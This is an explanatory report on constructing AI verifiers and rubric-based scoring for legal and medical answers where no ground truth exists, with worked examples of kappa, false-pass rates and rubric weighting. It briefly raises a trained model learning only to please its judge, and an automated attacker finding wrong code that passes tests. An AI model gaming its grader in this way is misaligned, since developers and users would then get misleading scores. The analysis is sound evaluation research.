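# Building verification procedures with AI where there is no ground truth

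## What it means for a domain to lack ground truth

Anyone who trains or uses an AI system needs some way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can often do this by comparing the final answer with a known result or running the code against a set of tests. Much of the work of lawyers and doctors has no comparable check. No answer key lists the contract clauses that a court would uphold, and a doctor who sends a patient home seldom learns at once whether that was right. Developers have therefore begun to create checks for such work, partly with AI systems. A model may write the scoring criteria or compare an output with a clinical guideline or a statute, or several models may score the same output as a panel. How useful such a check is depends on exactly what the domain lacked.

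In this report, ground truth means a correct answer, fixed independently of the judge, that an output can be compared with. A verification procedure is a repeatable method that takes an output and the available evidence and returns a verdict or a score. A verifier is the program, model or combination of both that carries out the procedure. A judge model is a language model that reads an output and decides whether it meets a standard. The most important part of the definition of ground truth is independence from the judge. A sum has the same value whatever the checker reports, so a second calculation can expose a faulty checker. When a judge model scores a legal memo, there may be no independently correct answer to compare the score with.

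### How training uses a verifier's score

Verifiers can be used to train the systems they check, as well as to control quality. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one example. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each question, and a rule-based program checked the final result of a maths problem or ran submitted code against test cases. The training program then gave each answer the weight (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, where r is the answer's score. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are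 right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The first version of the model, which had no human-written solutions to copy, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition.

The name for this practice, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier recipes scored answers with a reward model, a network that had learned from examples which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. For one set of mathematical problems, the function extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the stored answer. Verifiable rewards are thus training signals that come from an automatic check of correctness. The roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* came from mathematics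 and from instructions with constraints that a program can test, and the team left more complex verifiers to later work.

### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this dependence on checking into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The law holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei adds a stronger prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

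1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to a single problem by how good they are, instead of only sorting right from wrong.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade meet the first four conditions. This supports the law less than it seems to because, as he notes, a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. His account of the mechanism is more persuasive: quick, plentiful and accurate scores allow many training steps with a lot of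 signal in each. Wei calls ease of training "proportional" to verifiability, but he measures neither, so the law is best read to mean only that training gets easier as verifiability increases.

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it, as with a sudoku. For other tasks the two take about the same work (Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers), and for some, checking takes more. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

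Where a task falls on this scale depends partly on preparation. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written the answer key. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, can check any number of later programs in seconds. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. Even with a list of famous Dutch footballers, checking an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player" still takes some work if the name is not on the list. Constructed verification is conceivable because people can partly create verifiability through such preparation.

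*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for testing AI systems, describes a rough way to tell whether such preparation can succeed. Two experts read the task description and separately write a check for answers. If the description is complete, any answer that passes one check should also pass the other. According to the guide, task writers should reject tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun.

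*DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its human examples. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects tasks with an automatic check to advance "possibly beyond the ability of top experts". The stronger claim for constructed checks is that if people build a check for a task that has none and train AI against it, the AI may come to do work that no human could do or even check.

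### A contract clause and a chest pain

Two ordinary questions, one from law and one from medicine, show how the five conditions apply outside mathematics. The first is whether an employer can enforce a clause that bars a departing sales manager from working for a competitor for a year. The second is whether a fifty-five-year-old man who reports chest pain needs emergency care. The entries below rest on general knowledge of the two professions, not on measurement.

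| Condition | Is the clause enforceable? | Does the pain need emergency care? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | In part. Lawyers agree where a statute voids such clauses and differ where the test is reasonableness | Largely, in hindsight. Doctors agree that a heart attack needed it |
| Speed | No. A ruling takes months or years, and most clauses never reach a court | No. Tests take hours and follow-up takes weeks |
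| Scale | No for fresh rulings, yes for comparison with decided cases | Yes for past hospital records, no for new patients |
| Low noise | Doubtful. Rulings vary with the judge, the evidence and the advocacy | Doubtful. Some patients at high risk go home and come to no harm |
| Continuous reward | Hardly. A court enforces the clause, narrows it or refuses | Yes. Triage scales grade urgency |

Neither question meets the conditions as it stands, but preparation helps with both. A hospital can collect old cases of chest pain and records of what happened to each patient in the following month, then hide the outcomes and use them as an answer key. A law firm can do the same with decided cases on restrictive clauses. The legal key is weaker because it contains only disputes fought to judgment, which are likely to be the close ones, so a verifier built on it is of little use for the many clauses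 that nobody contests. The hospital's key is also incomplete, because records may stop for patients who were sent home and never came back.

The two-expert test from *Good Benchmarks* also separates these questions. If two cardiologists each wrote a check for "did this patient turn out to have a heart attack?", they would probably accept the same answers. Two employment lawyers who each wrote a check for "is a year reasonable for a sales manager?" might accept different answers without either being mistaken.

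### What is missing when there is no ground truth

The lawyers disagree because no court has ruled yet, and the hospital has no answer because the month isn't over. People describe both of these situations, and several others, as having no ground truth, but a better check helps much more in some of them than in others.

Sometimes the truth becomes known only long after a decision. The lawyer Rahul Matthan, in a column for Mint, gives the examples of a borrower's creditworthiness and the efficacy of a medical treatment. Developers can shorten the wait by training a model on old cases whose outcomes are already known. In WBUR's *This doctor says he can make AI in health care safer* (2025), Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, describes work by Regina Barzilay of MIT on a breast cancer screening model that learns from old mammograms paired with the patients' outcomes over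 the next five years. Because the model learns from what happened to the patients, it need not reproduce radiologists' mistakes. Obermeyer says that it reads mammograms better than any radiologist can, but this is an admirer's description on the radio, not a trial result. The method still requires training cases that are at least five years old, and nobody can confirm a new prediction at the time the model makes it.

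Ground truth can also be missing because checking takes too much work, which is a different obstacle from delay. Every factual statement in a long research report is true or false when it is written, but finding out which may take longer than writing the report did. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a controlled study in which unassisted experts judged such statements against a hidden set of known answers and got only 60.8% right. The experts had the knowledge, but checking a single claim can mean reading at length across several documents, and people tire. More labour settles more of these claims, so cheap machine labour should help more here than where ground truth is missing for other reasons. The problem is common in healthcare, where verification requires either expensive human reviewers or complex arrangements of judge models, according to *Intrinsic Selection and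 Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026).

The answer may also depend on a fact that the question leaves out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls such tasks "ideally verifiable", meaning that an answer can be checked quickly once someone supplies the missing context, even if it remains hard to find. The paper compares that context to the certificate of an NP problem in computer science, which lets a program confirm a solution quickly without searching for it. For the sales manager's clause, the missing context includes the contract's governing law and the manager's actual duties.

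When the missing fact is a counterfactual, no amount of work can recover it. Suppose a doctor sends a man with chest pain to hospital, surgeons open a blocked artery, and he lives. No record can show what would have happened if he had stayed at home. *Verifiability* lists a resettable environment as its first requirement for practice by machine, so that the learner can start a new attempt, but a patient can't be reset. Randomised trials get round this for groups by comparing many treated patients with many similar untreated ones, which can show which policy does better on average. They can't show whether the decision was right for a particular patient. A careless check can even count a correct decision as a mistake, since a patient who recovers because of prompt treatment can look, in the outcome data, like one who never needed it.

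In other fields the truth is what qualified people agree on. Matthan's example in Mint is the August 2006 vote in Prague in which 424 astronomers stripped Pluto of its status as a planet. Observation could not have settled the matter, because the astronomers were choosing a definition. In such fields a verifier is accurate if it reproduces what the experts would say. *LLM verification* (2025) holds that verification takes few resources where the ground truth is human judgement and many where it lies in the world. The two cases need to be distinguished, because expert agreement settles whether Pluto is a planet but is only evidence about whether a statement in a research report is true, as the 60.8% shows. A verifier that matched those experts perfectly would have reproduced their errors.

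A court ruling differs from all of these because the later decision creates the fact. Until the judge rules on the sales manager's clause, there is no outcome to discover. Matthan puts negotiation in the same group, since what the other side will accept depends on choices it has yet to make. He mentions a 2017 model, trained on two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions, that predicted outcomes with over 70% accuracy, and points out that such a system can at best guess at a decision that remains with the judges. He is right about that, but he also concludes that such domains offer no ground truth from which AI could learn. Past rulings can provide it for training because, much like a repaid loan, each one gives developers a fixed answer that they can hide from the model and then compare with its prediction. A better check can therefore improve forecasts of rulings, but it cannot supply the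 ruling itself, and it will do worst on new kinds of dispute, where past decisions give the least guidance and clients most want advice.

The last kind of question depends on values. A treatment may give a patient with advanced cancer three more months of life but make most of that time miserable. Doctors who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about whether to recommend it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* classes a task as unverifiable when this sort of disagreement remains after all the context has been provided. A verifier is useful only after somebody has chosen which values to apply. If the patient has said that she prefers comfort to time, it can test whether the advice respects that preference. A similar problem affects whole products. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, observe that generative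 health technology has no settled benchmarks for what good looks like. Part of the reason is that nobody has yet decided what should count as good.

Real questions mix these kinds of missing ground truth. In the chest pain example, the diagnosis arrives late, the benefit of treatment is a counterfactual, and the threshold for calling an ambulance is a value judgement about how many needless trips are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack. Old hospital records help a great deal with checking the diagnosis, but they can't help set the threshold. In the clause example, searching the statutes and precedents just takes a lot of work, while the outcome of a close case depends on a decision that hasn't been made. A developer who announces a verifier for "medicine" or "law" has usually built one for only some of these parts. Better checks mainly help with the parts where the answer arrives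 late or takes a lot of work to find.

### False passes, false rejections and agreement by chance

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. A false pass accepts an output that should fail, and a false rejection turns away one that should pass; the machine-learning literature calls them false positives and false negatives. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define the two rates as conditional probabilities. The false-pass rate is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, given that the output is in fact wrong. The false-rejection rate is the probability that it rejects an output, given that the output is in fact right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, combine the two into one number:

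J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-rejection rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0. If a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by J, which weakens the training signal.

Both errors occur even where ground truth exists. A program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a code change that passed the tests although it was known to be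 wrong.

Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The checker's false-rejection rate, which is the share of all correct answers that it rejects, can be far lower than this share of rejected answers.

To compute any of these figures, somebody must know which answers are right. Where nobody does, the usual substitute is to compare the verifier with another judge, often a human expert, and to count how often the two agree. Raw agreement flatters both of them, because two judges who pass most of what they see will often agree by luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

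κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance alone would produce. Suppose that an expert and a judge model each read the same 100 answers, that each passes 80, and that they give the same verdict on 72. Only one set of counts fits those figures:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
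| Expert passes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Expert rejects | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Two judges who each passed 80% of the answers at random would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with this expert on 80 of the 100, more than the 72 observed here, but its kappa would be zero.

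The table also shows that, if the expert is always right, the judge does much worse on bad answers than on good ones. It rejects 14 of the 80 good answers, a false-rejection rate of 17.5%, and passes 14 of the 20 bad ones, a false-pass rate of 70%. J is 0.125, the same as kappa, as it always is when the judge and the expert pass the same share of answers. The denominator matters here too, because the 14 false rejections are 17.5% of the good answers but 70% of the judge's 20 rejections. If a pass means that a patient can safely stay at home, the 14 false passes are patients whom the expert would have sent to hospital.

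*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains that kappa falls as the cases become more lopsided, even when the percentage of agreement stays the same. If the expert and the judge had each passed 50 answers and again agreed on 72, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.44. Comparing kappas from two sets of answers therefore requires knowing how many answers passed in each. Kappa also combines both directions of error into one figure, and *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) suggests computing agreement separately for each category of verdict when the direction matters.

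Alongside kappa, some developers already track the false-pass rate, which measures how often a verifier accepts bad work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a verifier for AI systems that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In one experiment, a coding agent tried to improve the verifier's code and prompts, and had to raise kappa without raising the false-pass rate. The set-up automatically undid any change that let more bad work through, even if it raised kappa.

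## Breaking a judgement into criteria

The most direct way to use a judge model is to show it a question and an answer and ask for a mark out of ten. Such a mark is hard to dispute or correct, because nobody can tell whether a 6 reflects a missed diagnosis or a clumsy sentence. Teachers have the same problem when they mark essays, and many use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring one piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes three levels of detail from educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, and an analytic rubric gives a graded mark for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric lists statements that an answer either satisfies or doesn't, so the judge can check each one without grading by degree. Developers of medical and legal rubrics have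 mostly chosen atomic rubrics.

### Writing and weighting the criteria

Experts usually write a rubric for one question at a time. In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote rubrics for Chinese legal questions, some from real users and some in the style of the national legal examination. For each question, they wrote a reference answer and then a list of about 19 things a good answer should contain or avoid. A response that takes a different route from the reference answer can still score well.

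For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave similar instructions to the 182 professionals who wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each criterion had to be correct, test exactly one thing, contain all the information needed to mark it, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. The criteria could not repeat each other, and together they had to cover everything in a perfect answer.

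That final rule puts the expert knowledge in the rubric, so the judge needs less of it. A judge must know which statute is right to apply the criterion "cites the right statute". If the criterion names the article and states the rule, the judge only has to check the response against it. This is the main reason to expect a judge model to do better with a rubric than without one.

The experts then weight the criteria. In PRBench, they first chose one of six severity levels for each criterion and then a whole number within that level's range. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points, an important one 4 to 7 and a slightly important one 1 to 3. The other three levels are for faults, which are things the answer should not do, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. These levels have the same ranges below zero, so an answer that meets a fault criterion loses points.

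A rubric also needs checking. In PRBench, an independent expert marked each finished criterion as valid or not, and agreement between experts reached 93.9%. Chen, Li and colleagues added a test in which they scored answers from three models of the same family but different sizes. They flagged a question if a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one, or if the scores failed to separate better answers from worse ones, and they dropped it if repairs didn't help. The test catches vague criteria, but it relies on the larger model giving the better answer, so it may also remove questions that larger models get wrong. The experts' work cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, and the final benchmark has 649. The cost of roughly $240 per usable question is an obvious incentive to have a model write the criteria instead.

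### Marking the answer and adding up

The judge model compares the answer with each criterion and returns yes or no. A program then computes the score:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Dividing by the positive weights means that a complete answer without faults scores 1, however many criteria there are. Suppose the fifty-five-year-old man with chest pain receives this answer: "Chest pain at your age can be serious, so you should go to hospital now. Or you could wait until morning and see if it eases." A short rubric might mark it as follows.

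| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the patient to emergency care | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Advises the patient to wait | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| Total | 18 positive points | | 5 |

The score is 5/18, or 0.28. Without its second sentence, the same answer would score 13/18, or 0.72. An answer that asked about duration in plain language and never mentioned hospital would score 8/18, or 0.44, ranking above the contradictory one. Some doctors would reverse that order, since the contradictory answer at least mentions emergency care, and others would fail both. The ranking depends on the weights, which somebody chose before seeing either answer. An answer that only advised waiting, in plain language, would score below zero, at −5/18.

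A worked case in LexRubric shows how separate marks help a reader. Three creditors had claims on the same car: a repairer who had kept it because of an unpaid bill, a lender with a registered mortgage, and a second lender who had taken the car as a pledge. The model correctly ranked the repairer first, the mortgage lender second and the pledge lender third. It earned 26 points, 8 for each of two statements about priority and 10 for the final order. It earned none for several criteria that required it to cite articles of the Chinese Civil Code, and none for advising the user to check the registration records, which it did not do. A lawyer can see from these marks that the answer was right on the law but gave no authority for it.

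The marks also reveal a flaw in the rubric. One criterion required the answer both to cite Article 456 and to state that a lien on movable property outranks an earlier mortgage, although LexRubric's instructions forbid experts to combine a citation with any other requirement. The answer stated the rule without citing the article and got zero for that criterion. An overall mark out of ten would have hidden both the missing citation and the badly written criterion.

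Judge models agree with experts on such criteria about as closely as experts agree with each other. In PRBench, two experts marked the same answers to 101 questions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 with each other. PRBench's judge model, o4-mini, averaged 0.603 with the two experts. In LexRubric, the judge model and a legal expert gave the same mark on 79.4% of criteria on average, also a kappa of 0.589. When the judge and the experts each ranked six AI systems by total score, they put 90% of the pairs in the same order.

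The ranking agrees better than the marks because random errors tend to cancel over hundreds of criteria. A judge can therefore be reliable enough to rank two systems but too unreliable to approve a single answer for a client. Errors that all go in one direction don't cancel, however many criteria the judge marks.

### HealthBench and the limits of agreement among physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is a written statement worth a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, records whether the answer met each criterion. The conversations cover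 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and the criteria fall into five categories, including accuracy, completeness and communication.

To test this grader, OpenAI used 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, and had 186 of the physicians mark whether particular answers met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 marks. They cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion, usually with two physicians marking each.

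GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that the physician agrees with and the share of the physician's "met" marks that the grader also gives. Macro F1 averages this figure with the same figure for "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking every criterion as met. Doing so here would score only about 0.44, even though physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met.

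OpenAI's evaluation put agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians in the same range as agreement among physicians, 55% to 75%. By a plain count, a typical pair of physicians agreed on about 78% of the cases, since physicians split on only 22.5% of them. That is close to the 79.4% in LexRubric. But 77% of the physicians' marks were positive, so chance agreement is 65% and kappa is only about 0.37. The judge in LexRubric had a kappa of 0.589, so the marks there must have been closer to an even split. A grader that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other can therefore still make many mistakes, and these marks alone are not enough to tell whether the grader or the physician made them.

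Breaking the judgement into criteria evidently didn't remove the disagreement. Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context (30.0% of cases), and they disagreed on criteria about emergency referrals in 25.8% of cases. These two kinds include two of the four criteria in the chest pain example, the question about duration and the advice to seek emergency care.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the differences come from. The physician explained 2.4% of the variance in the marks, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians can't be the main cause. The criterion explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% specific to the case. They treat this remainder as a measure of noise in the physicians' judgement, but it also includes real differences between answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't. Their second analysis is more informative because it looks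 at disagreement directly. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the most contested criteria would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Missing information affected disagreement more than medical uncertainty did. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when the case was clear, but they hardly changed when the medicine itself was uncertain. This fits the earlier point that some questions become checkable once somebody supplies the missing fact. However, missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variance, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

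A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions, each with a physician-developed rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that this benchmark adjusts its scores for length. A long answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, and under the simple formula it loses points for the extra text only if a fault criterion covers it. Length doesn't guarantee a high score, though. In PRBench, the three systems with the longest answers wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones.

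### Deriving criteria from court judgments

A court judgment sets out what each side argued and what the court decided about each argument. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure in LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model extracted the issues from each judgment and arranged them in a tree, and the researchers inspected and corrected the 300 trees in the test set by hand.

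In one case, a family sued an insurer for payment after a death. The top of the tree is the claim that the insurer must pay. Below it is whether the death counted as an accident under the policy, which required a sudden, fortuitous and external event. Whether the event was external depends on whether the man choked or died of an existing illness. The model being tested receives the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 found the right issue but concluded from a paramedic's report that the man had choked, which the court did not accept. A Korean model, EXAONE-3.5, never broke the main issue into its parts. Checking only the final order would not distinguish these two mistakes.

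The LEGIT score has a maximum of 10. The correct final order earns 5 points. If the tree has N issues below the top, each issue that the answer mentions earns 2/N points, and deciding that issue as the court did earns another 3/N. For example, if a tree has four such issues, an answer that mentions three, decides two of them correctly and gets the order wrong scores 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 3 points. The same answer with the right order would score 8. A correct guess of "claim dismissed" with no analysis would score 5, the same as a full and correct analysis of every issue that ended in the wrong order.

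Lee and colleagues had two groups of licensed lawyers mark answers to 44 of the problems. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also counts a large difference between two scores as worse than a small one. Agreement between the two groups was 0.87, well above the usual minimum of 0.67. Agreement with the lawyers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 for the stronger judge models, from OpenAI and Google, so not all of them met the minimum. Google's smaller Gemma 3 models did worse, at 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version and 0.20 for the 4-billion one.

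When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it was usually because it gave credit for a legal concept that resembled the one in the judgment but differed from it in law. This report calls such errors false passes. The model seldom refused credit that the lawyers gave, so its errors went mostly in one direction, and marking more issues won't cancel them out. The rubric specified exactly what to look for, but deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing in law still took legal knowledge.

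The lawyers' 0.87 is much better than the physicians' agreement on HealthBench, although the two figures come from different measures and the legal sample is small. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. LEGIT leaves out judgments in which the court had discretion over the order, such as criminal sentences within a range. It also takes its criteria from a court's decision, so the lawyers compared an answer with a ruling, whereas many of the physicians' criteria required them to judge what would have been appropriate. The method is therefore least useful for open questions such as the sales manager's clause. The facts are also biased, because a model extracts them from the whole judgment, and judges tend to describe the facts that support the decision they have reached.

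### Training on rubric scores

A rubric score is a number, so a training program can use it in place of an exact check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this in medicine and science. The paper points out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with the correct answer as its only criterion and a weight of 1. When all the answers in a group sampled for one question get the same score, the model has nothing to learn from them, and this rarely happens with a longer rubric.

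The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 questions in each field. As in DeepSeek-R1, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini acted as the judge. Other models had written the rubrics from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward:

- In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.
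- In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list with its labels of importance and gives one mark from 1 to 10.

Their explicit formula divides by the sum of all weights, which would give wrong scores if some were negative. In the chest pain example that sum is 10, so a perfect answer would score 1.8. The researchers avoid this by rewording negative criteria as positive ones, so "advises the patient to wait" at −8 would become "does not advise the patient to wait" at +8. The contradictory answer then gets 13/26, or 0.50, instead of 0.28, and an empty answer gets 8/26 because it doesn't advise the patient to wait. Under the DeepSeek-R1 formula, the rewording has no effect on training. It adds the same amount to all 16 scores and rescales them, and the formula cancels both changes, so the sizes of the weights matter only relative to each other.

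The simplest baseline had the same judge give a mark from 1 to 10 with no rubric. Implicit aggregation beat it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The rubric's advantage was much smaller over a second baseline, in which the judge compared each answer with a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required.

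Gunjal and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. In the rubric row below, the model that wrote the rubric was given the reference answer.

| HealthBench score after training | No reference answer | With reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
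| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Mark out of ten, with rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Either aid alone adds about 8 points, and both together add 12. The paper's weakest rubric method produced 32.0%, compared with 31.7% for marking against a reference, which hardly supports the paper's claim that even this method is significantly better. Rubrics written by physicians produced 34.8%, about the same as the best model-written ones.

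HealthBench favours this method because it also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o mini marked both the training answers and the final answers. A model that had only learned to produce answers that judge scores highly would also have improved. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model learned something beyond the rubric, because that benchmark has stored answers that don't depend on a judge. Lee and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained a model on LEGIT's scores. It decided more issues correctly but mentioned fewer issues overall.

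Rubrics also helped judges of every size choose between an answer that a practitioner had approved and a deliberately altered version of it, and the smallest judges gained most. This is a fairly easy task, however. The smallest Gemma model reached only 0.20 on LEGIT, which shows that a rubric can't replace all of the knowledge a judge lacks.

Implicit aggregation did better overall than the explicit sum. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8%, against 37.2% for the full rubrics), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In these experiments, most of the benefit seems to have come from giving the judge a broad list of things to look for, and little from weighting and adding up the criteria.

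### What a weighted sum assumes

Adding up marks treats the quality of an answer as the sum of its listed parts. One requirement is that the parts be separate. One rubric from the medical training set concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. It awards 5 points for applying a particular formula and 3 more for showing the steps of the same calculation. A doctor who reached the recommended dose by another method would lose 8 of the 22 positive points for a single departure from the reference answer.

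One part of a response can also change the value of another. In the chest pain example, the response gets all 10 points for "go to hospital now" even though its next sentence retracts that advice. An expert could write a criterion for that contradiction, but only if they thought of it, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list of criteria.

When scores are added up, strengths can also make up for faults. PRBench and LexRubric both use weights between −10 and +10. In PRBench, even a fault that makes an answer fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical can subtract no more points than one essential criterion adds. In a rubric with 90 positive points, an otherwise perfect answer with one −10 fault scores 80/90, or 89%. Chen, Li and colleagues' results show the same effect across whole systems. Kimi K2.6 had the highest total of the 18 models they tested, 75.2%,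 but scored only 42.6% on ethics and safety, which account for 500 of the 12,337 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on ethics and safety, at 72.7%, but came sixth overall. When somebody's liberty or health depends on the advice, a developer would do better to make a few criteria compulsory than to search for the right weights.

Some criteria still require a difficult judgement, though on a narrower question. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. Experts can replace it with "recommends urgent care", but then they have to be right that the patient needs it, and the rubric can't credit an answer that recommends something else because of a detail they missed.

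*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a score meant to stop answers from earning credit for scattered correct remarks. Each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases has 30 unweighted criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 scores zero, and any other scores (number met − 9)/21. Across 11 models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, and the new score from 17.8% to 32.9%. Zheng, Li and colleagues interpret the difference of about 20 points as a gap in clinical coverage, but the formula alone produces a difference of that size. For example, an answer that meets 15 criteria scores 50% by share met and 29% by the formula. Because all criteria count equally, an answer can also reach the threshold of 10 without meeting the most important one.

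The threshold of 10 came from answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians marked these answers, which met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average, or 34%. All 11 models scored higher. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.1 marked the models' answers, which covered all the cases. But Zheng and colleagues had already removed cases on which leading models scored above 50%, which should have helped the physicians. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 also outscored doctors on HealthBench. The models may give better advice, or the rubrics may include everything their writers could think of, while a working doctor writes down only the two or three things that the patient needs to hear. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because a sensible omission loses the same points as an oversight.

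## Having an AI system write the check

Having a model write the criteria instead of an expert can cut the cost from hundreds of dollars per question to a few cents, but the knowledge in the rubric then has to come from somewhere else. *Rubrics as Rewards* took it from reference answers. Without a reference answer, the model has to work from its own attempts, the records of the case, or the question alone. The quality of the rubric depends heavily on which of these sources the model has.

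### Criteria from the model's own attempts

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, trained small models on HealthBench conversations without using any human answers or criteria. Training repeats five steps for each conversation:

1. The model in training writes eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the eight answers, but not the question, and merges them into a single answer called a pseudo-reference.
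3. The frozen copy writes five or more yes-or-no criteria that describe the merged answer.
4. GPT-4o marks each of the eight answers against each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets.
5. The training program compares each reward with the group's average, using the same formula as DeepSeek-R1.

For a question about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might include "suggests lifestyle modifications" and "avoids providing a definitive diagnosis".

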